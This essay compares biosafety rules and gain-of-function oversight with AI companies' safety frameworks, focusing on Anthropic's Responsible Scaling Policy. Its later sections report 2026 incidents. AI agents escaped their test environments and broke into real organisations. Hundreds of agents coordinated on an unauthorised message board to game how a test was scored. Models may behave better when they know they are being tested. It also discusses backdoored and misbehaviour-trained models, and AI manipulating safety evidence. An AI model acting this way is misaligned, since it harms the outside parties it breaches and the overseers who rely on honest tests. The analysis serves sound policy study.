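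That body is officially called the "independent third-party" review body, but the name overstates its independence. Funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report. GAO, the congressional watchdog, notes that bills introduced in the Senate and House in March 2025 would have created an independent board with power to approve such funding.

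If a project may have become prohibited research, the scientist must stop it immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failure to recognise or report this can lead to the loss of current funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. A violation by one scientist can count against the whole institution. Agencies must also write compliance into the payment terms of each award. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, this exposes institutions to the False Claims Act. That law allows triple damages and lets insiders sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money.

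Most of the system still depends on scientists classifying their own work. The review body may audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations that a project carries no such risk, but it is not required to audit any.

### What the policy does not reach

The prohibition works through federal funding. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must review all its life sciences research and report dangerous privately funded work once a year, but the policy doesn't ban that work. The policy only strongly encourages organisations with no federal funding to adopt similar checks, and implies that refusing may hurt their chances of getting public money later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute.

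Public funding still gives the government strong influence over biological research. NIH (2026) describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and few universities could afford five years without its grants. The government can also change grant conditions without waiting for Congress, as it did to pause research in 2014 and 2025. However, the next administration can easily undo rules made this way.

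The policy's second gap is computational work. The policy covers any plan to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but "purely computational" work stays legal, even when it produces designs for new agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose to set up a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology and did not change the funding.

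There is a case for drawing the line at laboratory work, since a design infects nobody and the same software is useful for medicine. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that an AI model had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked when they made them. The model's developers had left viruses that infect people out of its training data, which the 2026 policy would not have required. But a design is a file that anyone can copy and send to a country with looser rules, so a check at the laboratory stage comes late.

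The company that makes the DNA is one place to catch a bad design. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening of DNA orders. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* for November 2026 include a Science report on biosecurity experts' "tempered praise" for new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

### Objections, and the state of play in December 2026

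Microbiologists objected mainly to the policy's breadth. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but thinks shutting down such broad categories of research would make the country worse at handling outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should spend on safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked in Infection Control Today what gap another committee would fill (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

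The worry that the policy is too broad is fair. Researchers routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs, and this changes which species a virus infects. Whether the policy forbids such a project then depends on whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences", a phrase the policy defines loosely. An institution facing a five-year penalty will probably stop a project if it is unsure. The policy is also inconsistent. It opens by ruling out some research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the medical benefits against the harm.

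The better training Segal proposes lowers the chance of an accident, but if Lipsitch and Inglesby are even roughly right about the size of the loss, a much lower chance might still be too high. Not every virologist sided with ASM. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy's ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and on any revival of the 1918 flu virus, which American scientists had rebuilt in 2005. He traces most of the seven outcomes to a 2004 National Academies report that he thinks people neglected.

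The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body. One passage gave them until 17 November to issue guidance, but another gave them until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the November date and keeps flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy but mentions neither the guidance nor the review body, which is only weak evidence of delay. If the agencies were late, some of the projects that NIH stopped in mid-2025 had been waiting for almost a year and a half by December.

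NIH is replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. A draft published in August 2026, open for comment until 19 October, would extend them from recombinant DNA to nearly all work with hazardous biological material. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), compliance would still be a condition of funding, and institutions would have to report every incident in the two highest grades of laboratory, including potential exposures. Better accident figures would help anyone who wanted to repeat the calculation that Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about.

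### Gain-of-function research on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited gain-of-function research as one example of a dangerous technology that society had halted before. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. The halt on gain-of-function research had worked because one funder could stop paying for it, whereas the AI companies had no such funder.

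The comparison is more useful when applied to particular kinds of AI work. The AI version could be defined as research that gives a model an ability almost nobody wants it to have, such as recognising when it is being tested so that it can behave better than usual. The argument for doing this research is the same as the virologists' argument, that nobody can find out whether a safety test would catch a dangerous trait without a model that has it.

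Researchers can test an AI model for dangerous abilities in two ways. They can ask a finished model hard questions about hacking or biology to find out what it can already do, which is closer to studying a wild virus than to altering one. They can also train the model to get better at those things, which is more like altering the virus. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The copies stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, and it released the originals.

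That AI experiment had a very similar purpose to Fouchier's, but it added less to the danger. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough skill and compute could try the same training, so the researchers were testing in advance for a risk that the release would create. The ferret virus, by contrast, might never have arisen in nature. The AI experiment would look worse if the company had meant to keep the weights private, because the altered copy would then be one more thing to steal.

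Researchers also train models to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, as Anthropic's did with the models that misbehaved when given a signal. Sometimes the misbehaviour goes further than they planned. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and that it then began giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. Under a rule like the 2026 policy, an unexpected result of that kind would start the 24-hour deadline.

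Such work has been fairly safe so far, mainly because the models were too weak to do much harm. In this they resemble the weakened bacteria of Asilomar. They also share a drawback with the ferret experiments, since results may not carry over to stronger models. Researchers are therefore under pressure to repeat the work on stronger models, where a leak would matter more. Publication also carries some risk, because later models may learn from text that describes the bad behaviour.

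Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute. Developers do this to make models more useful, but the models gain dangerous skills along with the useful ones. Scaling is the least like gain-of-function research in its intent, but the 2026 policy covers work with "a substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome regardless of intent. If an AI rule copied that wording and listed, for example, expert help with building weapons as a forbidden outcome, it might well cover the training of every new frontier model. That would amount to a ban or a licensing system for the whole industry, which is much more than most people have in mind when they propose rules for risky experiments.

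A regulator also could not enforce such a rule by withdrawing grants. The government could put conditions in its own contracts with AI companies, but a company could refuse those contracts and keep its other customers. To regulate the companies directly, the government would need a law like the one Cambridge passed in 1977 for laboratories in the city.

A law would also have to contend with AI companies' incentives. If NIH stops a flu experiment, a university loses a grant and perhaps some papers, whereas an AI company that stops a training run may lose its next product. Its staff would therefore have a strong commercial reason to declare that a project raises no concerns, so a scheme that begins with self-classification would need far more auditing than "up to" a quarter.

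The list of forbidden outcomes is even harder to copy in AI policy. Hardly anyone needs a more contagious bird flu except to study it. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them, and it is probably good at ordinary programming too. A regulator could list narrower abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers without permission, but training that improves general computer skills may also produce that ability. Developers can often forecast a new model's average performance, but they are much worse at predicting its particular abilities and may have to build the model to discover them.

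The duty to stop and report is less demanding because it requires no forecast. Developers would only need a short list of warning signs and tests for them during training. A company that found one would halt the run and tell a regulator within a day, and the two could then debate what it meant. The 2026 policy penalises failing to recognise such a result as well as failing to report it. An AI rule would need the same provision, because otherwise developers could comply most easily by not testing.

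## Laboratory safety levels as a model for AI companies, 2023–2026

Biosafety levels set the precautions for experiments that scientists may do under funding rules. Anthropic borrowed graded levels for its first safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published broadly similar frameworks. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had stopped defining levels for future models. By then, AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

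### How a laboratory gets its level

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH describe the four levels in a manual that they first published in 1984.

| Level | Typical germ | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and an ordinary open bench |
| 2 | Salmonella, hepatitis B virus | Restricted entry, and a ventilated cabinet for work that might splash or spray |
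| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, which infect people through the air | Two sets of doors, air drawn inwards, and all open work inside cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, and filtered exhaust air |

The safety level depends on the work as well as the germ. A hospital may test a patient's sample for anthrax at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the bacteria in bulk should work at level 3. The lead scientist chooses the level based on how the germ spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a vaccine or drug exists, and what the experiment will involve. A committee at the institution usually reviews the choice. Under the manual, a new germ closely related to one that needs level 4 should also be handled at level 4 until there is enough evidence to lower the level.

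A scientist who has no laboratory of the right level is not supposed to do the work at all.

### Guidance and law

The manual is advisory, but funders such as NIH can make it binding through grant terms. A private American laboratory that takes no public money and avoids the most dangerous germs faces little regulation beyond general workplace safety law. In December 2022, a city code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty building and found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with vials labelled as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Federal prosecutors later charged its operator over the sale of unapproved medical tests, not over biosafety.

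The law is much stricter for "select agents", several dozen germs and toxins that include anthrax, plague and Ebola. Congress ordered controls on shipping them in 1996, a year after an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by post, and extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Any public or private laboratory that holds a select agent must register with CDC or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, and government inspectors visit. Holding an agent without registering can lead to five years in prison.

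Regulators have used these powers. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease people usually get from livestock, and the university failed to report it. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, obtained the records a year later. The CDC then suspended all select-agent research at the university, which paid a $1 million fine.

### Anthropic's version

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards". The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning cases where an AI model directly caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests of what a model could do determined which precautions it needed.

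| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, ways to report problems |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Criminals are unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and a state could do so only at significant expense | Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic releases it only if they find no risk of catastrophe |
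| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

The security measures correspond to a laboratory's doors and air filters, because both are meant to stop something dangerous from getting out. The conditions for use have no close counterpart in biology, because laboratories don't sell millions of customers access to their pathogens.

Anthropic measured the risk of misuse against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' AI models out of that baseline so that one company's carelessness could not excuse another's. When assessing a model, it also counted any ability that someone could add for less than 1 percent of the model's training cost.

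The highest biosafety levels deal with germs that exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic acknowledged this large difference in its policy and compared the situation to "building the airplane while flying it".

Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a model's release whenever it could not meet the precautions for the level the model had reached. The equivalent rule in biology is that a scientist without a level 4 laboratory does not work on Ebola. Safety levels need such a rule to limit what people do as well as describe the danger.

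### ASL-3 takes effect

Anthropic loosened the system before it had to use the third level. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was well short of the dangerous thresholds. The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, still called the levels "inspired by Biosafety Levels". Anthropic admitted that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that frequent deadlines led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below.

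On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could greatly help someone build a weapon, though it had not shown this to be the case. The decision resembled the biosafety manual's advice to handle an unfamiliar relative of a level 4 germ at level 4.

Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block those that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, because stealing them would mean moving a very large file. Its plans had included planting fake weights as bait for intruders and requiring more than one person to approve access to the real ones.

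Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but a laboratory could not remove a threat from the select-agent rules the week before an inspection.

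### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version with the narrower insider rule, still contained a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved unexpectedly hard, the political climate had turned against regulation, and Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone. RAND, a research organisation that grades protection against the theft of model weights, had described its top grade as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

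Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that its own precautions are weaker. The policy does not require a delay if competitors are close behind and careless.

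Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3" for protections already in place, which it says it will maintain or improve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also says that the rewritten policy lowered none of the existing safeguards. For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments.

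An Anthropic executive defended the change, saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but he accepted that it was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. In a second post, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

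Anthropic reasonably argues that if a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. Laboratories have less of this problem because the select-agent rules also apply to all their American rivals, so compliance doesn't put a laboratory far behind. The argument therefore supports binding every AI company by law. It is a weaker reason for dropping the promise in February 2026, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

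### Finding out how dangerous a model is

A microbiologist choosing a biosafety level usually works from years of medical research on the germ, whereas an AI company has to discover what a new model can do. In The Irish Times article *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically require slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND pointed out in the same article that nobody can run the complete test, because it would mean having someone build a biological weapon.

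Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, though, and Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

The threshold for automating AI research has been just as hard to apply. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic measures progress multiplicatively, so if extra compute and better methods together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the same time.

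In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's overall pace.

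Version 2.2 had required security strong enough to stop theft by states at a similar threshold, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't provide that security. Under version 3.4, the company must do ambitious security research, keep records of all its critical development work, and let an outside expert review its risk reports. It has to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or has weaker precautions than they do. Clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google release rival models every few months.

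### The escapes of 2026

An AI agent is a model that can use software and take many steps on its own. Companies test agents' hacking skills by having them attack practice systems. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

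On 26 August OpenAI published its findings alongside reports from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

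Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four took place in cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

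Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training aimed at new releases, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September OpenAI said it would pause again, halting most work in which its most capable models use software tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot during training on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government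 Sites...*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Anthropic still paused in August, about six months after it deleted its promise to pause. It had said in April that it remained free to stop whenever it thought best. Each company decided for itself which work to pause and when it was safe to resume, whereas CDC made both decisions for Texas A&M.

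The escapes also expose a circular problem: an AI company has to test a model to learn what containment it needs, but it has to contain the model during the test. Biologists can usually avoid this, because they know roughly what is in the vial before they open it. They have also had decades to learn the most common ways their barriers fail, such as through needles, mislabelled samples and old drains, and engineers can test an air filter with harmless particles. In the 2026 tests, the companies learned that their barriers were inadequate only after agents had reached somebody else's computers.

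### Containing something that acts

A virus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing the filter above it. Viruses can evolve, and bacteria exposed to a drug may become resistant, but neither can search for weaknesses in its containment. An inspector who finds that a safety cabinet works in March can therefore expect it to work in June if nobody has damaged it.

The same inference is unsafe for an AI agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took many different steps and shared what they found, so a barrier that stopped one approach would not necessarily stop the next. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic warns of this in its share prospectus, according to the Korea Times, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If so, a model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence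 of how it will behave in use.

The risk report also includes a review of Anthropic's risk assessment by Claude, the model being assessed. A second reader may catch mistakes, but a model with something to hide would be an unreliable reviewer. Anthropic recognises the general problem in its policy, which recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

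Laboratories' experience of guarding against people is more useful here than biosafety, which has little to offer. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was allowed to be in the laboratory, so no air filter could have stopped the attack. Laboratories protect themselves from insiders by screening staff, limiting what each person can access and keeping logs. Anthropic similarly plans to search its records of development work for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

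Even this comparison has limits, because a laboratory employs a few dozen people who know they could go to prison, while a company may run thousands of copies of an AI agent that the threat of prison doesn't deter. But the company has one advantage over a laboratory director, because it can record everything an agent writes and shut the agent down at once.

The select-agent practice of approving people as well as places works better when AI companies apply it to their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind vet users who want access to their models' advanced scientific abilities. The Irish Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI companies can "piggyback" on the protocols of drug companies, whose staff already handle dangerous germs. But each AI company decides which customers to trust, while the FBI screens people who want access to select agents.

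### Who hears about an escape, and who sets the rules

A select-agent laboratory must notify the government immediately if it discovers a theft, loss or release. A release counts even if the germ only got past its first barrier and nobody fell ill. The government's published yearly totals usually include well over a hundred possible releases, most of them minor exposures of staff, so regulators hear about many small failures for every serious one.

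California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it did not have to report an AI agent that broke into another business's systems. A rule modelled on the select-agent programme would cover any AI agent that got out of its test environment, whether or not it did any harm.

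The AI companies still disclosed their escapes faster than some biologists have. OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents as the attackers, and Anthropic took more than three months from its earliest breach to disclose it. Texas A&M concealed a laboratory infection from regulators for over a year, and Soviet officials lied about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade. But OpenAI would have had difficulty keeping its incident secret, because the company its agents attacked could detect the intrusion and was willing to announce it.

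Biology's regulators are not always independent of the laboratories they oversee either. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in England, probably through old drains, and infected nearby cattle. The government department that licensed the site was also a major customer of the research institute there. A review criticised this conflict of interest and recommended that the national workplace safety regulator take over the department's regulatory role.

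Anthropic writes its own policy, which its board can change after consulting a trust that the company created to protect its public mission. The company issued nine versions in under three years, while the biosafety manual went through six editions in 36 years. Some revisions corrected real mistakes, and rules in a young field need revising more often, but this arrangement also makes it easy for a company to change a rule it would otherwise break.

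New laws only partly solve this. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, so a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily enforceable. Anthropic also grades its own progress. In October 2026 its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met, ahead of schedule, a goal it had set itself, which was to match outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its weapons classifiers. Anthropic also built the testing system and made the comparison.

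The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its systems as employees, and that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in independent AI assessment. The article proposes legally required audits of safety controls, modelled on the audits of financial controls that American law has required since 2002. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes principles for legislation and writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

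### Can AI companies learn the way laboratories did?

Defenders of the AI companies can reply that biosafety was once voluntary too and improved through accidents. The history largely supports them. In 1976 the American microbiologist Robert Pike published a survey of almost 4,000 laboratory infections, of which only about a fifth had followed a known accident. This suggested that workers were inhaling germs without noticing, and helped make the case for ventilated cabinets. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died after catching smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Within three years Britain had made it compulsory to report work with the most dangerous germs to the authorities.

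AI companies have begun to learn in a similar way. Nobody is known to have died from the escapes of 2026, which led to pauses, outside investigations and tighter controls.

Laboratories had time that AI companies may not have, because germs change far more slowly than frontier models. Laboratory accidents also tended to infect a worker first, which gave everyone else a warning and often a chance to stop the spread. An AI agent that escapes may do damage far from the company, and the company may first learn of it from the victim.

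The reply also leaves out that accidents led to enforcement and stricter rules in biosafety. Texas A&M lost its permission to work after failing to report an infection, and Parker's death helped turn voluntary notification into law. Anthropic's pledge to pause instead weakened from a firm promise in 2023 to a conditional one in 2026. For AI to follow the same path as biosafety, legislators will have to act on small escapes like those of 2026, because the companies can't bind one another.

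## The charge that AI companies create the danger they promise to prevent

Few laws limit what an AI company may build, so the companies largely decide how much risk to take. They also warn the public about where that risk could lead. Many critics object to this combination, and a few have compared AI companies with virologists who make germs more dangerous. Their accusations differ, so a reply that answers one may not answer another.

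### Who compares AI companies with virus laboratories

The March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training mentioned gain-of-function research only to show that a halt was possible. By 2026, other writers were using the comparison to accuse AI companies of creating the danger they promise to prevent.

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, did so that August in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He wrote that AI developers seem to be pushing the technology's limits "without any clear restraint", as he believes virologists did, and he called the summer's break-ins by AI agents the industry's own "lab leaks". He wants a legal duty to report AI incidents, federal attention to models that companies use only internally, and perhaps speed limits, which he thinks would be futile unless China accepted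 them too. He praises the government for banning the funding of gain-of-function research but rejects a ban on AI development. He also assumes that such research caused the Covid pandemic, which is still disputed, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that in both fields the people doing the work had too much say over whether it was safe.

In October the virologist Rasmussen (2026) defended her field in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* by retelling the year's AI incidents as if viruses had escaped from rival laboratories. A virus from one laboratory infects a competitor, another reaches Europe, and the laboratory admits it only because the competitor is about to report it. A second laboratory boasts of a virus so dangerous that only a few powerful laboratories may know about it. After each episode an imaginary bystander asks for an investigation, then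 for stricter rules, then for outside oversight, and Congress does not answer. Rasmussen objects to the double standard of saying that virologists can't be trusted to regulate themselves while letting AI companies do so. Despite her title, she does not accuse the companies of making weapons.

Her satire slightly overstates virology's caution when it says that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". The law controls work on the most dangerous germs, but experts argued for years over whether the ferret flu experiments, which were legal and publicly funded, took such a risk. The retelling also makes AI agents look more like viruses than they are. A virus needs only a new host to multiply, while an agent that breaks into an ordinary computer usually won't find the chips it needs to run a copy of itself.

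The virologist Wain-Hobson, who welcomed the July 2026 ban on risky research, takes the other side of that argument. He says his colleagues dismissed warnings for more than a decade that their experiments could cause a catastrophe, and he thinks even a 1 percent chance of disaster from AI would be reason to put stops in place. He also borrows a point from the debate over mirror organisms, that researchers who stop only a step or two short of a dangerous result may leave the rest easy for somebody else.

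Comparisons with weapons programmes are rarer. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compared the AI industry's quarrel with governments in September 2026 to President Truman's quarrel with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bombs. He meant the comparison partly as sympathy for the builders, who were frightened when the politicians were not.

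Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want nobody to build superintelligence, criticize AI companies by comparing them with makers of cars and aircraft. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* discusses Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both are still very large companies. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that cutting corners often helps a company compete, so the market won't reliably remove the reckless ones.

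### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. AI companies build systems that, by their own account, could cause a catastrophe.
2. A company's work makes the catastrophe more likely than if the company had stayed out.
3. Its safety research and the benefits of its products do not make up for the added risk.
4. Almost none of the people who would suffer have agreed to the risk.
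5. So the company should stop, or build only what an outside authority permits.

The companies hardly contest the first step. Wain-Hobson collects some of their staff's estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third steps, and some versions of the charge don't depend on either.

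One version of the charge is that Anthropic is hypocritical because it says AI could be disastrous and sells it anyway. But even proven hypocrisy would be weak evidence about the danger, since a doctor who smokes can still be right about lung cancer. There is also some evidence that the fear is sincere. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. If he is right, they mean their warnings and think their own involvement helps. Their sincerity is only modestly reassuring, since Ken Alibek also thought he was defending his country when he helped build the Soviet germ arsenal.

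The charge of recklessness depends on the first three steps. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe any team could build superintelligence with present methods without causing a catastrophe. They think Anthropic looks responsible only because observers are "grading on a curve", and that in a normal industry nobody would praise the restraint of a company that knowingly endangered billions of lives. Amodei answers that AI is not a gamble with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. That is true, but his own estimate of the risk, 10 to 25 percent, presumably already allows for people trying to build it well.

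Critics who object to self-regulation need not dispute the second and third steps, because a company might lower the total risk and still be the wrong party to judge its own work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself when a few companies are racing for customers and investors. Wain-Hobson quotes Philipp Hennig, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, as saying that any large commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter oversight than AI companies do. The companies find this objection the hardest to resist. Amodei has largely stopped resisting it and now asks for laws that would require audits and place evaluators inside companies.

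Other critics think the talk of safety is a sales technique. According to Alberto, some readers of Amodei's September essay took it for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had already filed a draft prospectus with American regulators. A slower race would favor the company in the lead, and Karpf adds that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market and seemed to be winning the race it wanted to slow.

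Anthropic's warnings have also cost it something, however. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users of its new model, Fable 5, and the company took the model down. The anonymous biologist who wrote Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* thinks Anthropic partly brought this on itself by comparing advanced AI with nuclear weapons. The biologist calls the company's statements about biology "fear-mongering" and says it has shown little competence in the subject. One question in a biology test that Anthropic published asks which human organ a set of data came from, but the genes belong to mice. (The post's sponsor sells training tools to AI companies, and so has its own reasons to dislike heavy regulation.)

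The charge of fear-mongering, that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, is in tension with the charge of recklessness, that it plays the danger down. They could both be true if the company overstates what today's models can do and understates what later ones might do. A critic who makes both charges should specify which models each is about.

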